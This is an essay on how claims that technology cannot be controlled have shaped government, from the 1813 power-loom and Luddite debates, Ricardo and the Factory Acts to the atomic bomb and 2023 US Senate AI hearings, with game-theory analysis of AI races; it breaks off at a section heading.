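# How claims that technology is beyond control have shaped government, from the power loom to AI

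## What it means to say that a technology cannot be controlled

For about two centuries, people have told governments that some new technology is beyond their control. They have said this about factory machinery, nuclear weapons, the internet, social media and artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes to stop a law and sometimes to get one passed sooner. An uncontrollability claim is a claim that nobody can any longer govern a technology's invention, spread, use or effects. Some of these claims were accurate, others were wrong, and a few may have come true only because enough people believed them.

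On 12 September 2023, Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI legislation that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), gives his reasons: developers had published the algorithms, anyone could send the software abroad "at the press of a button", and no country or company held a "chokepoint" through which AI development had to pass.

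Dally still saw a role for regulation. He concluded that rules would need the participation of every major power, and he accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. He also dismissed as "science fiction" the fear that a very capable AI might escape its operators. He therefore held both that people would always control the machines and that no single government could control the technology. These views are consistent because the first is about what an operator can do with a particular machine, while the second, like other uncontrollability claims, is about what governments can do with a technology.

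### Autonomous technology and technological determinism

Many of these claims rest on the idea of autonomous technology, that technology develops by its own logic, outside human direction. Technological determinism is a wider family of views, on which technical change follows its own course, shapes society, or does both. Merritt Roe Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of essays by historians, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Marx's remark is about how mills shape society, so someone could accept it and still think that people chose the steam-mill.

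Determinism also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, sorts them using distinctions from Bruce Bimber and Sally Wyatt. The "nomological" version holds that technology drives social change in predictable, law-like ways. The "normative" version holds that technology is out of control because societies have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency and profit, which means they could start applying other standards again. "Justificatory" determinism is the habit of defending something by saying that technology left no choice.

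Historians who have studied where technologies come from mostly reject the strong version. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the household refrigerator as an example. It could have burned gas, but it runs on an electric motor because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought. Dotson doubts that many scholars ever believed the law-like version.

A respectable middle position is that large technical systems become harder to change as money, skills and interests gather around them. The historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum. An electricity network with three customers is easy to redesign. Once factories, engineers and lenders depend on it, redesign is still possible, but many people will have reasons to prevent it.

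### Four forms of the claim

Uncontrollability claims take four forms, which speakers often run together.

- An inevitability claim is that the technology will come whatever anyone decides. The economist Lester Thurow, one of the targets of MIT Technology Review, described technological change as a "tectonic force" that people must obey and cannot master.
- A rivalry claim is that restraint is pointless because a competitor will go ahead. (Restraint here means a decision to slow, limit or forgo a technology that one could build or use.) Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected that a one-sided halt to the most advanced AI would "hand an enormous advantage to China".
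- An unenforceability claim is that a legislature could pass rules but nobody could make them work. Dally's remark about software and the press of a button is one.
- A lateness claim is that control was once possible but the moment has passed. The genie is the usual image. Ann Marsh, writing in Forbes in the 1990s about electronic tracking, put it more bluntly: "the damned thing is practically here".

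These claims are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. An inevitability claim is weakened if some country decided against the technology and remained without it. A rivalry claim depends on what the rival intends and can do. The test of an unenforceability claim is what happened when somebody tried to enforce a rule, and the test of a lateness claim is whether any rules that arrived late still worked.

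The rivalry claim is a prediction about what other people will choose, so unlike the other claims, it doesn't depend on a theory of technology. A minister who said "they will build it if we don't" might be right even if all the historians' evidence against determinism were sound.

### Control of what?

A government may try to control a technology's invention, its spread, its use, or who gains from it and who is harmed. The claim that a technology cannot be controlled can be true of one of these and false of another, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

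Marsh's line about tracking overlooks the difference between a technology's spread and its use. The tracking devices had indeed spread, and she concluded that the chips should fall where they may. But a law can still limit what a company does with the data. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the printed record of the 2023 hearing, records Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, telling senators that the act forbade his company to use children's data for tracking or advertising. The act restricted how companies used a technology whose spread it could not undo, though perhaps not completely. Senator Josh Hawley had remarked a moment before Smith's reply that, as far as he could tell, Microsoft's chatbot had no enforceable way of checking a child's age.

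Dally himself made a similar distinction at the hearing. *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, an article on the trade news site PYMNTS, reports him saying that AI models can fit on a USB drive and be trained in a data centre anywhere in the world, but that government can regulate their deployment and use. States similarly require driving licences even though knowledge of how to drive is widespread.

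"Spread" also means different things for algorithms and for the chips that run them. A published algorithm cannot be withdrawn, but someone has to manufacture and ship the chips. Dally himself testified that OpenAI's GPT-3 ran on thousands of Nvidia chips. He maintained that developers abroad had other viable suppliers. Whether they did is a factual question about the chip market, and it can't be settled by pointing out that software is easy to copy.

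In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders gave a lecture on AI that Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises as deterministic, because he spoke of AI as a force acting on the country from outside. Yet Sanders wanted a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund public health care. He more or less took the technology's arrival for granted, but proposed to govern how its gains were shared.

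Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified alongside Dally, urged lawmakers to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable". He argued that if they accept that idea and go straight to safeguards on use, they never ask whether a particular system, such as software said to read emotions, should exist.

### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

Governments act on what they believe about a technology, and their actions can change whether the belief is accurate. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false when people first hold it but leads them to act in ways that make it true.

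Merton's example is a run in 1932 on the Last National Bank, which is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay. Each depositor who believes the rumour has good reason to withdraw his money before the others do, and each withdrawal makes the rumour more convincing. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the Last National becomes insolvent. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that he was right, a result Merton called a "reign of error". He noted that this does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. It does happen between states when two nations come to think a war "inevitable". Each answers the other's preparations with its own, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation helps to bring on the war.

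Merton also mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts doesn't happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, presumably hoped his warning would have this effect when he said that AI would be harder to contain than social media "if we let this horse get out of the barn".

The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives two tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy, which keep the term from being applied too widely. First, the outcome would have been different if the people concerned had believed something else. Second, at least some of them must misunderstand what happened, thinking that their belief was a response to the facts when it had produced them. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they all know this, so it is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling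 prophecy.

Biggs also compared Merton's parable of a bank run with the record of real American banks, which fits it poorly. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of the parable, the banks that failed already differed in their finances from those that survived, and the solvent ones could keep going because large depositors, who knew more, did not panic. A prophecy can bring about its own fulfilment, but one that came true may simply have been correct. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the bank's condition before the rumour.

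### A race between two states

The rivalry claim is the form most likely to work like the rumour, and simple arithmetic shows when it can. Suppose two states could each build a dangerous technology, and each chooses between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one state's payoffs, where higher is better. Its rival's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
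|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it estimates the probability that the rival will hold back as p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice only when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be greater than two-thirds.

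If the government starts out 80% confident that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back too. If its advisers then persuade it that the right figure is 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Neither the technology nor the rival has changed, and the rival may have fully intended to hold back. But once the rival sees that the government will race, it does better by racing too (2 instead of 0). Each state ends up with 2 where it could have had 4, and the advisers can cite the rival's programme as proof that they were right. As in the bank run, a belief has helped bring about what it predicted, though here only one of the two states had to hold it.

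The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing the losses from two possible mistakes. The state loses 2 by holding back if its rival races, and loses 1 by racing if its rival holds back, so restraint makes sense only if the probability that the rival will hold back is at least 2 out of 3. Anything that reduces the loss from restraining alone lowers this threshold. If inspections gave early warning of cheating and raised the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would drop to one-half.

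Change one number and the whole thing looks different. Let racing alone pay 5 instead of 3. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, and this is greater than 4p for every possible value of p. A state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race anyway, because 5 is more than 4. The rivalry claim is now accurate, and it causes nothing, since both states would have raced if nobody had ever made it. (It might still do some harm from outside the game, by convincing a government that the payoffs are fixed when a treaty with penalties could alter them.)

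Game theorists call the version with the 5 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with the 3 a trust dilemma, and researchers disagree about which one describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that it is a trust dilemma, because a system powerful enough to be worth racing for would carry such severe risks of war and loss of control that each state would prefer that nobody built it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, the chance that the rival will hold back only has to exceed one in nine for holding back to be the better choice. Roussel and colleagues find that either game is possible. In what they call the Trust world, mutual restraint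 and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on the states' confidence in each other. In their Preemption world, which arises when states are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, though growing as people take the danger more seriously.

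Nobody has measured these payoffs, and it is hard to see how anybody could. But one can sometimes check whether the rival was racing before the claim took hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people's abilities in all areas. It reports that the signs of a real race were missing at the time: governments were putting fairly little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. If that was right, a state that raced because it thought its rival was bound to race risked prompting that rival to start.

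### Questions for the historical record

Any episode in which someone told a government that a technology was beyond control raises the same few questions:

1. Which form did the claim take: inevitability, rivalry, unenforceability or lateness?
2. What was it about: the technology's invention, its spread, its use, or who gained and who suffered?
3. What did the government do, and did events bear the claim out?
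4. Did the claim alter the decision, or excuse one that the government had already made?

The last question, whether the claim influenced the decision or only justified it, is usually the hardest to answer. Biggs raises it against one of Merton's own examples. Merton held that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed black Americans were less intelligent, and that poor schooling then produced the poor results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly a rationalisation of hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief would have changed nothing, and it fails the counterfactual test. A minister or a company that says the technology left no alternative may also be rationalising. It helps to know whether the decision came before the claim, whether those who made the claim in public also made it in private, and whether they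 changed course when the facts behind it changed.

A claim that technology is beyond control sometimes begins as an excuse for government decisions and later influences them. Dotson, drawing on work by the historian Shane Hamilton, describes how the word "agribusiness" entered American politics in the mid-twentieth century. The word made large, centralised, industrial farming sound like the next stage of technology, and it helped to rationalise what the government was already doing to bring such farming about. As the public came to accept this picture, it became one of the reasons farm policy turned towards corporate subsidies.

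## Machinery in Britain, from the 1770s to the 1840s

The cotton trade started one of British politicians' first long arguments about whether anyone could hold back a machine. In the early 1760s a spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin many threads at once, Richard Arkwright's water frame moved the work into river-powered mills, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the two methods. Yarn became cheap, but people still wove it by hand, so employers competed for weavers. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) describes how weavers gained from mechanical spinning and then suffered when mechanical weaving took over.

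Mechanical weaving spread slowly. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the journalist Edward Baines, writing in 1835, put the number of power looms in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. According to Cunningham (1907), in *The Growth of English Industry and Commerce in Modern Times*, cotton weavers went from prosperity to starvation wages before the power loom came into use. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and the boom had drawn in too many people. The weavers' poverty therefore had at least two causes, overcrowding and the machine, and a government that could do nothing about the machine might still have reduced the overcrowding.

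### The old laws and their repeal

Parliament could draw on Tudor laws that regulated work and machinery. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades, which limited the number of workers, and let magistrates fix wages. Another Tudor act forbade gig-mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth. By 1800 the authorities had mostly stopped enforcing these laws. Cunningham notes that they allowed gig-mills because the machines did the work well.

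Woollen weavers campaigned for enforcement of the apprenticeship rule, but Parliament first suspended it for their trade and then, in 1809, repealed it. Cotton weavers wanted a minimum wage. George Rose introduced a bill in 1808 that would have given them one, but he told the House that he disagreed with its principle. A select committee rejected a minimum wage as impracticable and likely to make the distress worse.

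Many employers disagreed with the committee. *The Industrial Revolution*, a separately issued part of Cunningham's history, quotes a witness from Bolton who said that the leading manufacturers there generally wanted a minimum and that very few had objected. Small masters with little capital kept cutting the price they paid for weaving, and an employer who paid more would lose business to them unless a legal minimum bound everyone at once.

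Wage-fixing was also less unusual than the committee suggested. From 1773 to 1824, London magistrates set the pay of silk weavers in Spitalfields under a special act. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, cites the finding that a surprising number of masters wanted to keep the act because it gave the district "quietude and repose". Some of the silk trade, however, moved to places where the act did not apply. Masters could not have avoided a national minimum by moving elsewhere in Britain.

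In 1811 thousands of cotton workers from Manchester, Bolton and the west of Scotland petitioned for help. The committee that considered their petitions found "insuperable objections" to every proposal, according to *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* in Hansard, the printed record of Parliament. It argued that the case against labour-saving machines would once have been just as strong against the loom itself. That is a fair argument against banning machines, but it doesn't apply to wages. On wages, the committee said that interference would violate general principles "of the first importance" and soon make matters worse. It also refused grants of money, saying they would raise boundless expectations, and wrongly called the distress temporary.

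The next year the weavers discovered that they did not need a new law, because the act of 1563 already let magistrates fix their wages. When they applied to the magistrates, Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, responded by moving to repeal the act's wage clauses. Parliament repealed those in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. Scottish weavers who tried the same legal route faced criminal proceedings.

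The authorities neglected these laws, and Parliament removed them soon after workers tried to use them, so it is hard to call them unenforceable on this evidence. Parliament had also treated such matters as within its reach before. Hobsbawm writes that after the weavers' riots of 1726–7 in the West of England, it approved a collective agreement that gave the men most of what they wanted.

### The Luddites

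People now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology. The word comes from Ned Ludd, the imaginary leader in whose name workers broke machines from 1811. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire they attacked stocking frames, knitting machines of a type used for two centuries. The knitters objected to low piece rates, to the rents they paid for frames they did not own, and to cheap, badly made stockings that damaged the market. Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Most knitters worked at home in scattered villages, where an ordinary strike was hard to enforce, but breaking a frame stopped anyone from working on it.

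Some machine-breakers did want to get rid of machines. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth with heavy shears, faced a shearing frame that would make their skill worthless. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms. But even in these cases, complaints about machines were mixed with complaints about the terms of work. Randall's *Engines of Mischief* reproduces a letter in which the writer complains to a Mr Lewis about the pay of those who worked his machinery, particularly the shearing frames, and then threatens to burn every place that had any. A generation earlier, Lancashire rioters had smashed large spinning jennies but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home.

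The government sent 12,000 troops against the machine-breakers, more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The framework knitters had also tried lawful means, seeking a bill in 1812 against abuses in their trade, which the Commons passed but the Lords rejected.

Hobsbawm found places where riots delayed a particular machine, although he accepted that they could not have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole. The Luddites' defeat had created a general belief that machine-breaking never worked, which he thought too simple. The shearmen of Wiltshire rioted in 1802, and petitioners in 1816 recalled that during the war there had been "no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge", though the number was now growing daily. The delay lasted more than ten years, but by the time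 it ended the shearmen were in a weaker position.

### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

In 1821 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class, apart from the inconvenience of changing jobs, but now thought they were "often very injurious" to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that he probably changed his mind because the real wages of cotton weavers had not risen for decades. If so, he was reacting to overcrowding in the weaving trade as well as to the power loom, which was still fairly rare when he wrote.

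His example concerns a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 goes on wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. He takes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages.

One year the employer sets half of his men to building a machine. He still pays out £13,000, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. He is no poorer, but after taking his usual £2,000 he has just £5,500 left to employ people, because he can't use the machine to feed workers.

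| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

From then on, the machine and a much smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, which covers £5,500 in wages and the same £2,000 profit. Ricardo called the total output the gross produce and the part left for owners the net produce. He said he had been wrong to assume that the two always rose together. Owners care about the net produce, while employment depends on the gross. An owner may therefore gain from a machine that cuts his wage bill by more than half, since his £2,000 will now buy cheaper goods. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

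Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt Ricardo's example with modern production theory and found that the farming version works if the machine suits only land better than the poorest in use. Ricardo said the same reasoning applied to a cloth manufacturer, but they found that this version needs a much less plausible assumption, because cheaper cloth for workers would change the rate of profit. His theory was therefore weaker for cloth, the industry that had probably prompted it. They add that such strong assumptions serve to isolate the effect and do not mean that it is rare.

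Ricardo still argued against discouraging machines, because inventions usually arrive gradually and higher profits lead to savings that can be used to employ people again. He also made an early claim about rivalry between countries, writing that the "employment of machinery could never be safely discouraged in a State" because owners who could not earn the best return at home would send their capital abroad. A machine at home would reduce the demand for labour but still need people to build and run it, he argued, while capital sent abroad would employ nobody at home. He added that a country that refused machines might have to exchange goods that took two days' labour for foreign goods that took one.

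Ricardo's argument that discouraging machinery would drive capital abroad is better than most later versions, because he admits that machines can harm workers and compares that harm with the harm from restraint. But it depends on how readily capital moves. Earlier in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, to explain international trade, he had written that most men of property would accept lower profits at home rather than send their wealth abroad. He gave no evidence in the chapter on machinery that a modest burden on machines would overcome that reluctance. By the same reasoning, anything else that lowers an owner's return, such as a tax, a minimum wage or a shorter working day, might also drive capital away.

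### The hand-loom weavers

By the mid-1820s the power loom was competing with weavers who were already poor. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (1827), a report by Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration, described distress close to famine in Lancashire and parts of Scotland. It held that some suffering of this kind "must follow upon every new invention" that saves labour, but that a trading country should protect inventions all the same. It proposed sending weavers to North America, and hoped to move about 1,200 families, or between six and seven thousand people, for £75,000. There were more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton alone, so the scheme would have helped very few of them.

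In 1834 and 1835 a select committee under John Maxwell heard much evidence from the weavers' side. John Fielden, the MP for Oldham and a large cotton manufacturer, was the driving force. Maxwell introduced a minimum-wage bill in 1835, and the government opposed it outright. Fielden tried again in December 1837, and the Hansard record of that debate contains several forms of the claim that technology is beyond control.

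Fielden began with a survey of 876 families in Manchester, whose 1,740 looms earned about £332 a week, or under four shillings a loom. After rent, fuel, soap and candles, each person had three halfpence a day for food and clothing. No one in the debate denied that weavers were in distress, although Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, had figures showing that fewer families were out of work than in August. Charles Hindley, a mill owner who supported shorter factory hours, named machinery as one cause and made a lateness claim, saying it was "impossible, at this time of day, to go back". Philips made an unenforceability claim, that whenever trade was slack the weavers themselves would break the law by offering to work for less than the minimum.

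Philips had a point, because a minimum wage for cottage weavers would have been hard to police. A hungry weaver and his employer would both have had reason to hide the real price. By the 1830s, a higher wage for hand weaving would also have sent more of the work to the power looms. Another member, Sir Eardley Wilmot, told the House that machines could produce goods at a third of the hand-loom weavers' cost. Cunningham observes that cheap hand labour had been delaying mechanisation in cotton.

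The same objections were much weaker in 1808, when there were hardly any power looms, leading employers were ready to cooperate, and a minimum wage might have discouraged people from crowding into the trade. Nobody can be sure that it would have worked. But Parliament's refusal to set one helped create the conditions in which, by 1837, its members could say with some justice that it was too late.

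Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, did not believe any law could relieve the weavers, so he opposed appointing a royal commission to look into their condition, fearing it would raise false hopes. The House voted for one anyway. Thomson promised to help the commission and said he hoped its report would "set the question at rest". The government had thus reached its conclusion before the inquiry began. But Thomson seems to have been sincere, since he had argued against the inquiry when supporting it would have been easier.

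The commission worked from 1837 to 1841, and the economist Nassau Senior completed its final report. The report rejected any attempt to fix wages. The commissioners reasoned that no government could hold up weavers' pay while there were more weavers than the work could support. They thought the state could help indirectly, by making food cheaper and improving education. Otherwise they advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes one commissioner who wrote that "the best friends of the weaver" were those who would "advise and assist him" to find other work. Hindley had already told the Commons that weavers who tried this applied to the factories in vain, while official agents were bringing in farm labourers under contract.

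Estimates of the weavers' numbers vary. History of Information, a reference website, gives about 400,000 in all textiles around 1800 and a fall of 100,000 by 1840. For cotton alone, the statistician G. H. Wood later estimated 240,000 in the 1820s, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850. W. E. Hickson, who investigated for the commission, had just visited a room with 620 power looms and was surprised when everyone he asked said there were almost as many cotton hand-looms as ever. He supposed that the power looms had created a new market for their own cloth. Hickson may have been misled, or the collapse may have come mostly in the 1840s.

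The power loom mainly hurt hand-loom weavers who worked at home. Those who worked in factories "had little to complain of", *The Industrial Revolution* reports, and in the West of England cloth trade they seem to have found work as the power looms arrived. Hickson thought old weavers deserved the most sympathy because they had stayed in the trade hoping for better times while the young moved to other jobs.

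### The ban on exporting machinery

Parliament refused to restrict machines at home, calling such interference impossible or improper, yet it made an ambitious attempt to keep them from foreigners. From the 1770s a series of laws banned the export of textile machinery, and older laws forbade skilled artisans to work abroad.

The laws against artisans emigrating were the first to fail. Samuel Slater, who had memorized the design of Arkwright's machines, left England in 1789 and within two years was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son's works later sold machinery across Europe. Customs officers could not detect designs that emigrants had memorized, and in 1824 Parliament gave up and let artisans leave freely.

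Britain's ban on exporting machinery had some chance of working because machines were bulky, but smugglers took them apart and sent the pieces in separate shipments or hid them among legal exports. From 1825 the Board of Trade licensed the export of many kinds of machine but kept the ban on the main spinning and weaving machinery. This made customs officers' work even harder, because they had to tell forbidden parts from permitted ones in crates of ironwork. Babbage objected in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that the ban sacrificed the makers of machines to the supposed interests of the manufacturers who used them. Parliament repealed it in 1843, by which time Belgian, French, Swiss and American workshops could supply much of the machinery that British firms were forbidden to export.

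Writers on AI now cite this ban as proof that no one can contain a technology. It is fair evidence that a country cannot keep a widely used machine to itself for seventy years, especially when its mechanics can earn more abroad. But the ban may still have delayed the spread of machinery, because smuggling was slow and expensive, and a smuggled machine was of little use without someone who could set it up and repair it. Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles around 1850, though it also had cheap coal, experienced workers and a long start, so it is hard to say how much of its lead came from the ban.

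The ban's failure also strengthened Ricardo's argument. Capital that left Britain could compete with British mills only if it could buy good machines abroad, which the law in 1821 was supposed to prevent. If the ban had been fully effective, his warning would have been much weaker.

### Threshing machines after the Swing riots

Farm machinery came closer to showing that people could stop a machine. For centuries labourers had threshed corn by hand, beating out the grain with a flail. The work took much of the winter and, in some places, provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-driven threshing machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying these machines, and the riots spread across much of southern and eastern England. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", an invented name.

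In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They used old newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and, in 1830, more riots, although they had not been more riotous before.

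By this method, each additional machine led to about six and a half more riots, whereas the simple comparison gave fewer than one. The larger figure is probably too precise to rely on, because the advertisements miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had placed an advertisement. The direction of the effect still looks solid. The effect was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, presumably because labourers near a town could leave for other work.

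The state punished the rioters harshly, executing 19 people and transporting 481 to Australia, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians who wrote the standard account in 1969 (cited in Randall 2009, *Captain Swing*). Local people often sympathised with the rioters. Some farmers put their machines outside for the crowd to break, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines as much as any other property.

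Hobsbawm and Rudé found that threshing machines "did not return on the old scale" after the Swing riots of 1830, and they judged Swing the most successful machine-breaking movement of the century. Later historians have raised their count of incidents from 1,475 to 3,283 without overturning that judgement. Collins's evidence in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* supports it. Employers were still heeding the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. Many threshed their wheat by machine but kept the flail for barley so as not to displace too many men at once, and Collins mentions parish authorities who paid farmers to go on using the flail.

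The riots may not have been the only reason the threshing machine was slow to return. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate the effect of the labourers' threats from that of the farmers' own doubts about the machines. Farmers paid the local tax that supported the unemployed, so a machine that put men out of work in January saved its owner less than it seemed to. Ricardo's argument also had little force in farming, because tariffs protected British corn from foreign competition until 1846. A farmer who kept the flail was in little danger from a rival in France, whereas a cotton manufacturer who sold half his cloth abroad could have lost those sales by refusing the power loom. With enough force, a ban on power looms might have held for a few years, but British weavers would then have lost their export markets as other countries mechanised. The thresher's slow return is good evidence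 that people could delay the use of a machine for a generation where competition was weak and the savings were small.

### The Factory Acts

Limits on working hours tested a different claim, that machine owners could not afford to give their workers better terms. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve, and provided for four government inspectors. An act of 1844 extended the twelve-hour limit to women. Campaigners wanted a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers, which in practice would apply to nearly everyone because most mills could not run without those workers.

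Economists warned that shorter hours would drive trade away, and in 1837 Senior, who later wrote up the weavers' inquiry, made the most famous calculation in support. His example was a mill that ran eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours. The owner had invested £80,000 in the building and machines and £20,000 in materials and wages. A year's goods sold for £115,000, so Senior attributed £5,000 of annual sales to each daily half-hour. The first twenty half-hours replaced the £100,000 invested, the 21st covered wear and tear, and the last two produced the £10,000 profit. He argued that cutting the day by an hour would therefore eliminate the whole profit.

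Senior's mistake was to overlook that a mill uses less cotton when it runs for less time. The owner doesn't rebuild an £80,000 mill every year, so the £100,000 that he has to recover must consist largely of the £20,000 for materials and wages, spent about five times over. If that spending falls in proportion to the hours, cutting one hour from the working day loses him £10,000 in sales but saves nearly £8,700, so his profit falls from £10,000 to about £8,700. If instead half of the spending is wages, and he pays the same weekly wage for the shorter week, his profit falls to about £4,300. In both cases the owner has a real reason to object, but he still makes a profit, whereas Senior had predicted ruin.

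Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, and a compromise in 1850 settled on ten and a half hours. British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. This growth shows that neither the collapse of profits that Senior predicted nor the flight of capital that Ricardo's reasoning implied took place. It doesn't prove that the law cost nothing, since trade was booming for other reasons and Britain had a technical lead that a weaker competitor would have lacked. Robert Owen had earlier shortened the day at his New Lanark mills and continued to make money, but in Cunningham's view the experts ignored his experience.

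The law may have protected children less than its supporters believed. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in textiles was already in relative decline before the 1833 Act, because new machinery needed fewer small helpers and rising adult wages made families less dependent on a child's pay. He thought the Act worked like a tax on employing children and sped up the decline. Enforcement was also patchy at first. England had no general registration of births until 1837, so inspectors often had to guess a child's age, and Cunningham thought that they could not effectively stop the overworking of children until the law limited women's hours as well. Parliament responded to these failures by tightening the law, whereas it had abandoned the export ban when that failed.

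John Fielden carried the Ten Hours Act through the Commons ten years after he had failed to get anything for the hand-loom weavers. Factories had ruined the weavers, but they had also gathered their own workers in places where inspectors could find them. The inspectors who enforced the Act had a few thousand mills to visit, each with a fixed address and a bell that the whole town could hear. A minimum wage for the weavers would have had to be enforced in tens of thousands of cottages and cellars.

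## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1955

Britain had tried for about seventy years to keep its textile machinery from foreigners. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the American bomb project told their government it could expect to keep the bomb to itself for only a few years. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned that physicists in other countries already knew the basic facts, and that Soviet scientists had understood them by 1940. The United States could not control the world's uranium supply, because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, would almost certainly find some of its own. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

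The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had passed on the design, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without the spying, the scientists' forecast would still have been roughly right. American secrecy also gave Soviet physicists a clue. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they noticed that an American journal was printing fewer papers on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and took this as confirmation that a bomb was a serious possibility.

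Many officials expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and too little precision industry, and one American war plan was based on the assumption that no other country would have the bomb until 1956. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) count this confidence among the reasons for weak American support for an agreement, since officials who were sure of staying ahead did not worry much about a race.

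### One premise, several policies

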